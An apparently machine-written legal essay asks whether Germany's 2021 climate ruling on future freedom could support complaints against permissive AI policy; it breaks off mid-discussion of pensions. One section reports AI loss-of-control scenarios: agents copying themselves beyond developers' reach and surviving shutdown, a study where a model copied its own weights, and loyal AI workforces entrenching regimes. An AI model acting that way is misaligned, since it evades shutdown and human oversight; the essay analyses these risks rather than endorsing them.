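# Applying the German climate ruling's protection of future freedom to irreversible AI outcomes

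## The climate ruling and the AI outcomes in question

On 24 March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided that part of the country's main climate statute violated fundamental rights. Lawyers mostly call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants. The court held that the statute left much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030, when people might face drastic restrictions on how they live, and that doing so without adequate planning already violated their freedom. This was unusual because any such restrictions were still years away. The court did not hold that Germany was emitting too much in 2021.

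Researchers who study advanced AI worry that what governments allow now could also take choices away from people later. They are concerned about AI systems that nobody can bring back under control, regimes that become permanent, and decisions that no later parliament can reverse. Whether the German court's argument applies to these outcomes depends on exactly what the court decided and on a few constitutional ideas it used to reach that decision.

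### The complaints and the decision

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) dealt with four complaints. Eleven people in Germany and two environmental associations had filed the oldest in 2018, before the statute existed, against the state's failure to act. The other three came from ten German minors, nine people living on German islands or near the coast, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal.

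Their common target became the Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019. The Act required greenhouse gas emissions to fall at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, and an annex broke this down into yearly amounts for each sector of the economy. Transport, for instance, could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 and 95 million in 2030. The Act also named greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 as the long-term goal, but it contained very little about the two decades in between. It required the federal government to set falling amounts for the later years only once, in 2025, by ordinance (a rule made by the executive). The Bundestag, the federal parliament, had to consent, but the Act counted it as consenting if it did not consider the ordinance within six sitting weeks.

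The complainants argued mainly that the 55% target was too weak to keep warming to 1.5°C and that the state was therefore failing to protect their lives, health and property. Some also claimed a "right to a future consistent with human dignity", but the court declined to settle its scope. Only the oldest complaint explicitly raised later restrictions as a matter of freedom in general. That was enough, because the court examines every fundamental right relevant to the subject before it, whether or not the complainant has relied on it.

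All eight judges agreed on the result. They found that the Act violated freedom because it lacked sufficient rules for the years after 2030. The legislator had until 31 December 2022 to supply them, and the existing targets stayed in force in the meantime, according to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). The judges found no breach of the duty to protect or of Article 20a, the constitution's environmental clause. The associations had no standing, and the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost.

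The complainants won an obligation to plan but no lower cap for the years before 2030. Helmut Philipp Aust, a professor of law in Berlin, thinks the court took a much larger step than this narrow result suggests. In *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate* (2022), he calls the court's treatment of time a doctrinal innovation. The German essay *Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht* makes a similar point. Observers had expected the protection argument to fail, and it did. The complainants won on the new argument about freedom, and parliament promptly rewrote the Act.

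### The constitutional ideas behind it

A constitutional complaint (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*) allows individuals to challenge a state act, including a statute, for violating their own fundamental rights under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. They must show that a violation is at least possible and that the act affects them presently, individually and directly. They therefore cannot sue purely on behalf of others. The two associations, which presented themselves as "advocates of nature", failed for that reason, and unborn generations have no individual rights that anyone could assert for them. But a law that burdens nearly everyone in the country still burdens each of them individually, so widespread harm would not by itself rule out a complaint about AI.

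Fundamental rights serve two functions in German law. As a defensive right, a fundamental right forbids the state to restrict somebody's freedom without justification. The same right can also ground a duty to protect, which requires the state to shield people from harm by others or by nature. Judges can review defensive rights closely because these rights prohibit a particular piece of state conduct. A duty to protect lets the state choose the means, so the Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. In the climate ruling, the court found no breach of this duty because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and legislated climate targets.

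The obvious complaint about AI is that the state must protect its people from dangerous systems built by private companies. Courts would apply the lenient test to that complaint, and a government that can point to the EU's AI Act would probably pass. *Neubauer* is attractive here because the judges treated a weak climate law much like an interference with freedom, which the state has to justify.

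The court relied on the general freedom of action, the broadest freedom available. Art. 2(1) of the Basic Law guarantees everyone the free development of their personality, and since its 1950s *Elfes* decision on the freedom to leave the country, the court has read this as covering all human conduct, subject to proportionate limits. Because the freedom is so broad, the judges did not have to predict which activities the state would restrict after 2030. Aust remarks that the court was not particularly specific about which right the Act had violated and got around the problem with this reading.

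Article 20a obliges the state to protect "the natural foundations of life and animals", mindful of its responsibility toward future generations. The environmental part dates from 1994. The article gives individuals no right they can enforce in court, and some commentators used to dismiss it as *Verfassungslyrik*, constitutional poetry. The court now treats it as law that judges can apply, and a restriction of a fundamental right is valid only if it is compatible with Article 20a.

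The court also gave two reasons why the constitution binds politicians on environmental protection. Democratic politics runs on short election cycles, which makes it slow to respond to long-term ecological concerns, and the future generations who will be worst affected have no voice in it. Both reasons would apply equally well to irreversible AI outcomes. But the wording of Article 20a covers only nature and animals, which is one of the main difficulties for a claimant.

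Proportionality is the test for whether the state may burden a right. The burden must be suitable for reaching a legitimate aim, necessary because no milder measure would work equally well, and reasonable when weighed against the aim. If a town closed all its streets to cars so that people could sleep, the closure would be suitable, but it would be unnecessary if a night-time speed limit worked equally well. In 2021 the court applied the test to a future burden, asking whether it was proportionate from the standpoint of the present.

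Judges check a legislator's forecasts more closely in some cases than in others. *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts*, by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), describes a scale that runs from a check for obvious error, through a check for plausibility, to intensive scrutiny of content. The legislator has particularly wide leeway where a matter is complex and still developing, and AI fits that description very well. But judges also consider the importance of the interests at risk, which favors closer review.

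### Loss of control, lock-in and foreclosed choice

Loss of control is the best defined of the three AI outcomes, but its wording has changed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as describing systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between extremely costly and impossible as critical for planning a response. The difference matters at least as much to a lawyer, because a later government still has a choice, however bad, only if regaining control is possible.

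One example is an AI agent with access to cloud computing that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer shuts down the original. In at least one laboratory study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (its trained parameters) to new servers when it had the opportunity. The report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It also estimated that the length of tasks agents can handle on their own had doubled every seven months since 2019, so such conclusions quickly go out of date. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in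 time.

That illustration is of *active* loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes a *passive* form, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the results. A state can bring this about by itself, one ministry at a time, and this might be easier to challenge in a complaint against the state than a rogue system in a private data centre.

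The term "loss of control" can also cover minor incidents. *Signals in the Noise* quotes an AI policy practitioner as saying it covers a "very wide spectrum", and by some definitions a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules has already escaped control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports a proposal to sort cases by severity and persistence. Persistence matters more for a claim modelled on *Neubauer*, because a severe failure that engineers can reverse within a week does not burden anyone's freedom in 2040.

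Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes it from path dependence, the much more common process by which earlier decisions shape later ones. Almost any policy creates some path dependence, and no constitution could forbid that.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the clearest example of lock-in. Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and supporters can desert. In the paper's example, a regime replaces its officials and soldiers with AI systems, so no official or soldier is left who could change sides. The regime keeps a stored copy of one perfectly loyal model and renews the whole workforce from that copy for as long as it likes.

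*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In its model of *N* agents, λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much humans and AI systems trust each other's opinions. The critical point is where (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ equals 1. Simulated groups converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a falsehood when it was 1.1. The result concerns a stylised group of Bayesian reasoners and shows nothing about any actual country, but it does illustrate how a small increase in mutual deference could tip a society into lock-in without anybody deciding to.

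A foreclosed democratic choice is a decision that later voters and parliaments can no longer make or reverse in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that AI systems would enforce, for instance by verifiably binding each side's automated military to the terms. Such a treaty could persist even if both parties came to regret it. Suppose Germany signed one with another country, and twenty years later new majorities in both countries wanted to leave. Germany would still have free elections and a working Bundestag, but a vote to leave would have no effect. Lock-in often forecloses choices too, but a democracy can also permanently lose a single decision while remaining a democracy in every other respect.

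Unlike most harm from AI, the three outcomes above damage the ability to correct things afterwards. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists more typical problems such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, which can cause physical injury, legal liability and financial loss. Such harm can be terrible, and it is final for a patient who dies of bad advice, but courts can still award damages, the developer can withdraw or retrain the model, and parliament can tighten the law the following year.

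### What a claimant would have to show

Legal writing on future generations mentions AI but contains little analysis of it. Sulyok's *Transforming the Rule of Law* lists AI with nuclear war and pandemics as a threat to future generations, but analyses only the environment. Aust considers whether a separate part of the ruling, the duty to cooperate internationally, might extend to nuclear security or pandemics, but warns that its tie to Article 20a speaks against sweeping conclusions. The question is whether a complainant could challenge permissive AI policy today for shifting a burden onto future freedom, even though nothing is visibly being used up. The climate judges could refer to a stock of permissible emissions that shrinks with every tonne emitted, whereas AI risk looks more like a gamble in which the harm may never occur.

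A claimant would first have to identify a German law or decision that allows the danger to grow, because a complaint about mere inaction would fall under the state's duty to protect. She would then need to identify a constitutional duty that will compel the state to restrict freedom later. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional law, points out that the court's 2021 reasoning depends on such a duty, because it makes the later restrictions legally inevitable. She would also have to show that the present law already fixes, irreversibly, how severe those restrictions will be (the court's term is an "advance interference-like effect"), and that they would curtail her own freedom. Finally, she would have to persuade the judges that the burden is disproportionate when judged today, while the legislature can still change course.

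## How the court found a present violation in future restrictions

The climate complainants had to show all of this themselves, when no law yet imposed the restrictions they feared. The Federal Constitutional Court set out its reasoning twice, first in deciding whether the complaints were admissible (paragraphs 116 to 133) and again in deciding whether they were justified (paragraphs 182 to 194). The two versions agree, but the first gives a fuller explanation.

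### From emissions to a present burden

The court's argument starts from the fact that nobody can remove CO2 from the atmosphere on a large scale with the methods known today. The temperature rises roughly in line with the total amount that people have emitted, so they can emit only a limited further amount if warming is to stop at a chosen temperature. This amount is the remaining carbon budget. A tonne of CO2 permanently uses up the same share of it whether Germany emits that tonne in 2021 or in 2035.

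Such a budget has no legal force until a rule forbids exceeding it. The court took that rule mainly from Article 20a, under which the state may not let warming continue indefinitely, and also relied on the state's duty to protect life, health and property. Article 20a doesn't mention a temperature, but parliament had named one in section 1 of the Climate Change Act, which adopted the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. The judges treated this goal as the constitutional standard that parliament had to meet. Parliament may still change the goal, but it must do so openly and justify any weaker goal under Article 20a.

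This step is easier to challenge than the physics. Jahn (2022), in *Internationaler Klimaschutz mithilfe nationaler Verfassungsgerichte*, points out that most statutes state their goals expressly and deliberately, so it is unclear why this one's goal should acquire constitutional rank. She would have taken the limit directly from the Paris Agreement, which parliament had approved by statute three years before it passed the Act. Either way, the limit came from a commitment German politicians had already made, so the judges did not have to choose a temperature themselves.

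The physical fact and the legal limit together mean that the constitution allows Germany to emit only a finite amount of CO2. Under paragraph 120, the state must balance Article 20a against other interests, including freedom. As warming proceeds and the remaining amount shrinks, climate protection gains weight relative to the freedom to emit. Once Germany has emitted the full amount, the state may permit an activity that causes emissions only if the freedom to engage in it still outweighs climate protection.

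In paragraph 117, the court explains why waiting until 2031 to challenge excessive restrictions might not have protected the complainants. Fundamental rights will still protect people against unreasonable restrictions then, but what counts as reasonable will depend partly on how urgent climate action has become. A ban on petrol cars that judges would strike down today could be proportionate once almost no CO2 budget remains, so drivers who challenged it then would probably lose.

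The severity of later restrictions also depends on how much time people have to prepare, as the court explains in paragraph 121. A ban on dirty trains and cars restricts people little if clean ones are already common, but may keep people at home otherwise. Developing clean alternatives and introducing them across the economy takes many years. A generous emissions allowance today therefore makes later restrictions more severe, because it shrinks the remaining budget and shortens the time left to switch.

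The court's central claim, in paragraph 187, is that today's emissions allowance affects later freedom "not only de facto but also de jure", in law as well as in fact. Almost everything a government does affects later life in fact. If it neglects its bridges, drivers will have to take detours, but no constitutional provision requires the detours. With emissions, constitutional law makes further prohibitions more urgent as the carbon budget shrinks. The court called this an advance interference-like effect. The state had to justify the allowance immediately, much as it would have to justify an ordinary interference with freedom, because the emissions would be irreversible.

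Suppose an island's only water source is a reservoir that no rain refills, and its constitution forbids the government to let the water fall below a marked line. A statute lets everyone water their lawns as much as they like until 2030. Nobody goes thirsty before then, but every litre used on lawns brings rationing closer. If nobody has built a desalination plant by the time rationing starts, the government will have to ration drinking water too. Under the court's reasoning, an islander could challenge the statute now.

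### The arithmetic

Whether the Climate Change Act resembled the lawn statute depended on how much CO2 Germany could still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel that advises the federal government, had published a calculation in 2020 based on the global carbon budgets of the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change. For a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 from 2018 onwards, and for 2°C it could emit 1,170. The council aimed for a 67% chance of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share proportional to its 1.1% of the world's population, which left the country 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

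The Act's annex allowed emissions of about 7 gigatonnes of CO2 equivalent up to 2030, a figure that includes other greenhouse gases. The 6.7-gigatonne budget covers only CO2, mainly because the other gases are short-lived. CO2 made up around 88% of German greenhouse gas emissions, so the annex allowed about 6.2 gigatonnes of it, or "a good 6" in the court's words. That leaves about half a gigatonne of the budget for after 2030. The court rounded more cautiously and said less than 1 gigatonne.

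Germany would still be emitting up to 45% of its 1990 level at the start of the 2030s. At that rate, according to paragraph 246, the remaining budget would barely last another year. The annex also left out emissions from land use and forestry and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping, which would reduce the remaining budget further. To stay within the budget, Germany would have to become climate neutral shortly after 2030, which the judges thought unlikely.

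These figures depend heavily on the chosen temperature. The German minors and the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal had put the national budget at 3.465 gigatonnes from 2020, a little over half of what the Act allowed by 2030. But with a limit somewhere between 1.75°C and 2°C, the court thought Germany might still stay within its budget. The judges remarked that even 1.75°C was not particularly strict, since the Act gave 1.5°C as the preferred limit.

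Because the true budget could be larger or smaller than 6.7 gigatonnes, the court refused to use the figure as an exact benchmark. It also noted that the Act would largely exhaust the council's budget by 2030 without exceeding it, and for these reasons it found no breach of Article 20a. Yet the same figures showed a considerable risk of harsh restrictions after 2030. This was enough for the complainants' claim about freedom, which required that a budget was running out but did not depend on knowing its exact size.

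### Who could complain

The complainants still had to show that the Act affected them presently, individually and directly. The court found a present effect even though the restrictions might be ten years away. It reasoned in paragraph 130 that the current law already created the risk of them, and that using up the CO2 budget was irreversible. If people had to wait for the restrictions before complaining, it might be too late for a complaint to help.

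The complainants were individually affected because they could expect to live under the measures themselves, even though nearly everyone else in Germany would too. In Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), the legal scholar Mathias Hong defends this by comparing it to a bomb that kills everyone in a town. He argues that the bomb violates each inhabitant's right to life, and that it would be cynical to conclude that it violates nobody's.

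Directness was harder to establish, since a law usually does not affect somebody directly if the harm depends on a further legal act, and here a later statute or ordinance would have to impose the restrictions. The court overcame this in paragraph 133 by again relying on irreversibility. The present law had already set the later restrictions in motion, and no later legislature could undo that.

One part of the complaints failed because it involved nothing irreversible. Section 4(6) of the Act empowered the government to set the emission amounts for the years after 2030, and some complainants argued that this power was too vague to satisfy the state's duty to protect them. The court replied that the provision only authorised later rules. If a later ordinance turned out to be unlawful, people could challenge it then, and nothing irreversible would have happened in the meantime. Unlike a permission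 to emit, a power to regulate later does not use up the carbon budget. The judges did examine section 4(6), but only when asking whether parliament had done enough to soften the burden created by the emissions themselves.

The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the theory, even though they had good reason to fear climate change, probably better reason than most people in Germany. The theory concerns the restrictions that a state will impose on people subject to its laws, and Germany would never impose its climate measures on somebody in Dhaka or Kathmandu. The court therefore ruled out their claim from the outset (para. 132). The theory protects people against the restrictions needed to stop climate change, and only as a side effect against climate change itself.

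The complainants living abroad could rely only on the duty to protect. The court did not decide whether Germany owes such a duty to people abroad, but it found no breach. It said the duty would differ from the one owed to people in Germany, because a state protects its own population partly by adapting to warming, for example with dykes and drought-resistant crops, and Germany cannot carry out such measures in another country. Someone abroad who feared an AI system that German law permits could also rely only on the duty to protect, unless German restrictions would one day apply to them.

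### Why the burden was disproportionate

An interference with freedom is lawful if the state can justify it, so the court still had to apply the proportionality test. Under paragraph 192, one generation may not use up large parts of the carbon budget while making a small share of the effort, if this leaves the next generation with a drastic burden and serious losses of freedom. The court conceded that even severe restrictions, such as the "emergency stop" the complainants had described, might be justified when the time came. Because of that danger, it examined the distribution of the burden in advance, while parliament could still change it.

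The council's figures could not establish that unacceptable restrictions were inevitable. If Germany's true budget was several gigatonnes larger than the council had calculated, an orderly transition remained possible, provided it started in good time. If the budget was smaller, the situation was worse than the council had calculated. Given this uncertainty, the court relied on a duty to keep the risk of serious violations small. It objected that parliament had allowed the amounts in the annex without taking precautions for the period afterwards, but did not object to the amounts themselves.

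The court had in mind a plan for reducing emissions as the necessary precaution. In paragraphs 248 to 254, it reasons that the state cannot invent every clean technology or prescribe every change in people's habits, but it can tell people early what is coming. If parliament announces that transport will be allowed only small amounts of emissions from a certain date, manufacturers have a reason to develop alternatives. People may also choose jobs and homes that require less travel. When the date arrives, the state can cut emissions from transport without taking much freedom away from anyone.

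Such a plan has to come early, extend far enough into the future and contain enough detail for people to act on. The court allowed parliament to proceed in stages rather than set a complete path to 2050, because nobody could predict technology that well and a path fixed too soon might even waste good opportunities. The plan was meant to make the later restrictions easier to bear, and would not necessarily reduce CO2 emissions before 2030.

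The court also required parliament to set the annual emission amounts itself or at least give the government criteria for calculating them. Art. 80(1) of the Basic Law allows parliament to delegate rule-making to the executive only if the statute defines the content, purpose and scope of the power, and decisions essential for fundamental rights must be made by statute. According to paragraph 265, the Bundestag's consent to a government ordinance was no substitute because it does not involve the public debate of an ordinary legislative procedure, in which the opposition takes part and newspapers report what is at stake.

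### The order and the new Act

A statute that violates the Basic Law is normally void, but the court kept the emission limits in force and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to act. Minnerop (2021) explains in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets* that striking down the limits would have left Germany with no statutory limits, which would have been even further from what the constitution required.

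Parliament needed far less time. The court published its decision on 29 April 2021, and the government announced new targets on 12 May. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 24 June, and it entered into force on 31 August. The amended law required Germany to cut emissions from 1990 levels by at least 65% by 2030 and at least 88% by 2040. It moved the target date for greenhouse gas neutrality from 2050 to 2045 and aimed for negative emissions after 2050.

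Parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, although the court had not ordered it to. Hong argues on Verfassungsblog that the ruling had also called the old target into question, because it was doubtful whether any plan for the later years could be constitutional if the earlier years stayed as they were. That is plausible, but politics surely helped too, since Germany held a federal election that September and climate protection was a main campaign theme. Jahn describes the political reaction as almost curiously positive. A claimant who won a similar order about AI could not count on parliament to go further than the order required.

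### A duty to protect in disguise?

German constitutional lawyers mostly welcomed the result but disagreed about the reasoning. Much of the dispute is about the court's use of the strict review that belongs to defensive rights, because critics doubt that the case involved a defensive right at all.

One of them is Christian Calliess, a law professor in Berlin who sat on the Advisory Council on the Environment until 2020 and helped write the reports on which the court relied. He finds the court's use of them convincing but admits that he may be biased. His doubts are about the law. In *Der Klimabeschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, Calliess (2023) observes that a defensive right normally requires the state to refrain from something. The climate ruling instead required parliament to legislate for the years after 2030, which is the typical consequence of a duty to protect. In his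 view, the court turned a duty to protect into a defensive right and could then apply the stricter test.

Calliess also finds no basis for the violation in the text of the constitution. Under the *Elfes* case law, the general freedom of action protects people from burdens that violate any part of the constitution. The complainants could therefore have relied on a breach of Article 20a by the Act, but the court found none. Calliess concludes that the violation rests only on a proportionality test extended over time, and he sees no reason to limit such a test to climate. It could also apply to public debt and social insurance, which would make the court a guardian of justice between generations, a task he thinks belongs to politics. He also worries that if almost any conduct counts as protected freedom and almost any later effect counts as interference, everyone can sue over everything. He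 would therefore require a special connection between the complainant and the challenged measure.

Jahn describes the theory as distributive justice presented as a defensive right. She points out that the complaint succeeded although the court had not established that anyone's rights would be violated, even in the future. The later restriction is uncertain and in a sense hypothetical. In her view, the state's actual wrong was doing too little for the young today, and the restriction is only a consequence of that.

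Jahn also suggests why the court chose this theory. If it had used the duty to protect to impose specific emission cuts, it would have had to draw them from scientific calculations containing value judgments that no parliament had agreed on, such as how to divide the global budget among countries. The new theory allowed the court to call the distribution unfair without saying what a fair one would be. Jahn thinks this explains the theory but does not justify it, because the court could have found a breach of the duty to protect and simply told parliament to improve the law. A Brussels court took a similar approach in June 2021, when it ruled against Belgium without prescribing any figures.

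Hong defends the theory as a new function of fundamental rights that lies between the two established ones. Like a duty to protect, it requires parliament to legislate, and like a defensive right, it is directed against state intervention, though in this case future intervention. His Verfassungsblog essay rejects the suspicion that the judges invented the right only because the duty to protect had not produced the result they wanted. On his reading, the duty to protect is the source of the threat, because it will one day force the state to restrict freedom. The new right defends people against those restrictions while there is still time to avoid them. He admits that the right was an innovation, but an interpretation can be new and still be a convincing reading of the existing text.

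This answers Calliess on Article 20a, at least in my reading of the two arguments side by side.

Article 20a matters to the theory because it will require restrictions later, even if no one has breached it yet. Jahn's objection is harder to answer. Hong refers to restrictions that are clearly foreseeable and otherwise irreversible, but the court itself could not say how severe they would be. Hong's defence works best where later restrictions are nearly certain, so it is less helpful for a danger that may never materialise.

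Two further critics think the court protected the wrong thing or placed the protection in the wrong part of the law. Minnerop objects that the court treated the carbon budget as a "freedom budget", sharing out the freedom to emit between younger and older people. In her view, this falls short of the full protection that Article 20a requires for future generations. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, argues that fundamental rights with a built-in time dimension are "not conceptually viable". She locates the protection of future interests in the legal relationships that fundamental rights create among individuals and between individuals and the state. She thinks the court's construction obscures how fully duties towards future people rest on fundamental rights, and her criticism does not reduce the state's obligations.

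Calliess's proposed alternative may be as important for a claim about AI as his criticism. In some cases outside environmental law, the court has reviewed the duty to protect more closely, asking whether the state's measures are sufficient for adequate and effective protection and rest on careful fact-finding and defensible assessments. Calliess would have applied this test to the climate. It does not require a budget, so a claimant could use it even if AI risk does not deplete one. But she would first have to persuade the court to apply it, and in 2021 the judges kept to the lenient test.

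Calliess considers the budget essential to the new theory and therefore doubts that lawyers can simply transfer the theory to pensions or public debt. Jahn agrees with Christoph Möllers and Nils Weinberg, who reject a simple transfer to other fields. Anyone who attempts a transfer has to show that the new field shares the features the court relied on.

### Six conditions

The ruling does not list its conditions, but six follow from its reasoning:

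1. The state has made a specific decision that permits the conduct from which the later burden arises. In the climate case, this was the set of provisions that fixed how much Germany could emit until 2030 (paragraphs 123 and 187).
2. An underlying duty in the constitution will compel the state to restrict freedom later, and this duty becomes more pressing as the problem grows (paragraphs 118 to 120 and 185).
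3. The permitted conduct uses up something finite, so that more use today means harsher restrictions later (paragraphs 119 to 122 and 186). Its exact size may be uncertain, but the court has since made clear that a budget must be at least roughly recognisable.
4. Nobody can reverse this effect afterwards, and a complaint made only when the restrictions arrive might come too late (paragraphs 130 and 187).
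5. The claimant can expect to live under the restrictions herself (paragraphs 131 and 132).
6. Judged from today, while the legislature can still change course, the law shifts a disproportionate burden into the future and lacks precautions that would lighten it (paragraphs 192 to 194 and 243 to 254).

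## Where courts have extended the theory and where they have refused

Since 2021, complainants have used the same reasoning to challenge state climate laws, the lack of a speed limit and the pension system. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to accept any of these complaints for decision, and its refusals help show which of the six conditions are essential. A chamber of three judges usually issues such refusals. It need not give reasons, and it applies the law as the full Senate of eight has stated it. The Senate could still take a different view.

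### State climate laws and a missing speed limit

The first test came within a year, when children and young adults filed eleven complaints against German states (*Länder*). They argued that a state's climate law was too weak or that the state had no such law, relying on the duty to protect and on the new theory. The court rejected the complaints on 18 January 2022 (1 BvR 1565/21 and others).

The judges agreed that Article 20a obliges the states, too, to protect the climate, but this general responsibility does not give a state's laws an advance interference-like effect. A law has that effect only if the legislature that passed it must itself keep within a total amount of emissions, even at the expense of freedom, and this total is at least roughly recognisable. The federal parliament has such a total, which follows from Article 20a and the temperature limit in the Climate Change Act, but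 no rule divides it among the sixteen states.

Brandenburg, for example, has about 3% of Germany's population, but its lignite power stations also supply electricity to people elsewhere. If the national emissions budget were divided among the states by population, Brandenburg would use up its share very quickly, whereas a share based on past emissions would last much longer. Neither the Basic Law nor the federal Act chooses between these methods. Even if Brandenburg did emit too much, the federal parliament could offset the excess with cuts anywhere in the country, so Brandenburg's own law would not determine how much freedom its residents lost.

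Germany as a whole had a legal duty to stop warming at a certain point, and the experts' figure that the court used in 2021 only estimated what that duty meant in tonnes. This answers the possible objection that the court was less demanding then, since it worked with a share of the global budget proportional to Germany's population although nothing in the Basic Law gives Germany such a share either. An expert could easily calculate a budget for Brandenburg, but it would have no legal force.

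The second refusal came on 15 December 2022 (1 BvR 2146/22). The complainants argued that parliament was doing too little about emissions, above all in transport, and pointed out that German motorways had no general speed limit. The court found that they had not adequately explained how this could violate their rights. A complaint based on the theory must in principle challenge the total emissions permitted, because as a rule only the total can shift a disproportionate burden into the future.

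The reason is that every tonne of CO2 does the same damage, whatever its source. A speed limit would cut emissions by a few million tonnes a year, whereas the Act of 2019 allowed over 6 billion tonnes up to 2030. Without a speed limit, parliament can make the same cut by replacing boilers or closing a power station earlier, so allowing fast driving doesn't by itself make anyone less free in 2035.

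The rule spares the court from judging every road and boiler in the country, but it also leaves no grounds for a challenge if Parliament sets a sound total and then fails to adopt the measures needed to meet it. Each missing measure would be too small to challenge, and there would be nothing wrong with the total itself.

### The climate complaints still pending

That gap is the subject of much of the current litigation. News coverage up to 2 December 2026 reported no decision on four complaints from 2024 (1 BvR 1699/24, 2098/24, 2113/24 and 2240/24). Rechtsanwälte Günther, the law firm representing Greenpeace and others in the last two, wrote to its clients on 20 July 2026 that it still could not say whether or when the court would hold a hearing. The letter, *Rundschreiben 7* (2026), also contains the firm's latest submission to the court. This is one side's account, but it sets out clearly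 what the court will have to decide.

Complaint 2113/24 concerns how the targets are enforced. Until 2024, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit had to present an immediate action programme. Under the amended Act, the government has to act only after the official council of climate experts has found an excess in two consecutive years. The council found an excess in 2024 but not in 2025, so this duty cannot arise before 2027, even though the 2026 projections again show an excess. In May 2026, the council concluded that Germany would miss its target for the whole period from 2021 to 2030.

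Complaint 2240/24 challenges the lack of measures, especially in transport. According to a circular Greenpeace published in March 2026, emissions from transport and from buildings had risen from the previous year. The government mainly denies that the constitution obliges it to do more, if the complainants' reply of 17 March 2026, also written by Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), describes its defence fairly. According to the reply, the government has not disputed the facts.

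A new heating law has since made the dispute more concrete. The old rules would have required new heating systems to run on at least 65% renewable energy, from July 2026 in cities with over 100,000 inhabitants and two years later elsewhere. On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag abolished this requirement and the ban on running fossil boilers from 2045. Owners of new gas heating will instead have to blend in a growing share of biofuel, from 10% in 2029 to 60% in 2040.

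The lawyers object that this creates a technological lock-in. Households that buy a gas boiler cannot switch to electricity without replacing it, so the purchase commits them to gas for many years. The lawyers' July submission therefore relies on a ban on regression (*Verschlechterungsverbot*), which they derive from Article 20a. In their view, parliament may weaken a climate measure only if it saves the additional emissions elsewhere.

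This is a clever response to the speed-limit order because the complainants do not ask the court to prescribe any particular measure. Parliament may replace one measure with another, and they object only when it removes one without replacing it, because this increases total emissions. Rechtsanwälte Günther told their clients that the point of the complaint is that future politicians should still be able to decide democratically and not merely manage disasters. Of all the arguments now before the court, this comes closest to the concern about foreclosed democratic choices.

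Others have challenged individual laws. Four young tenants and the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe have challenged the heating law, which they say allows fossil heating for decades to come (Kirchner, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, 1 October 2026). On 30 November the environmental association BUND, one of the 2021 complainants, announced a complaint against the law on capturing and storing CO2. It argues that the technology prolongs the use of fossil fuels instead of lowering emissions. The new case concerns three laws (Rhein-Zeitung, *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, 2026).

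If the court accepts any of these complaints, claimants will not always have to challenge the national total of permitted emissions. An AI claimant would benefit considerably if a single law could violate future freedom by committing people to one technology. If the court rejects the complaints for the same reason it rejected the speed-limit complaint, the AI claimant will have to look for something like a national total of permitted AI risk, and no German statute contains one.

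### Pensions as a test outside climate law

These cases all concern CO2, but a student asked the court to apply the theory to the statutory pension insurance, to which most employees in Germany must contribute. He challenged the 2025 pension package, which the Bundestag passed that December. Its main element guarantees a pension level of 48% until 2031, which means that someone who has earned the average wage for 45 years receives about 48% of that wage.

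The student argued that he was paying contributions without being able to expect benefits of equal value later, and that this violated his fundamental rights. The court declined to accept his complaint on 26 January 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* ("No intertemporal guarantee of freedom for the welfare state", 2026) argues that the order, though seemingly routine, makes the court's understanding of the intertemporal guarantee of freedom more precise and shows that the criteria of 2021 hold up.

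The student's situation superficially resembles that of the climate complainants, because older people benefit now, younger people bear the burden later, and politicians who depend on older voters have little reason to change this. But the two cases differ, as simple arithmetic shows.

German pensions work on a pay-as-you-go basis: this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions, and nobody saves them up for the contributor. Suppose there are *N* contributors and *R* pensioners, and that the average pension is a share *s* of the average wage. If contributions have to cover all pensions, the contribution rate *c* must be

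*c* = *s* × *R* / *N*.

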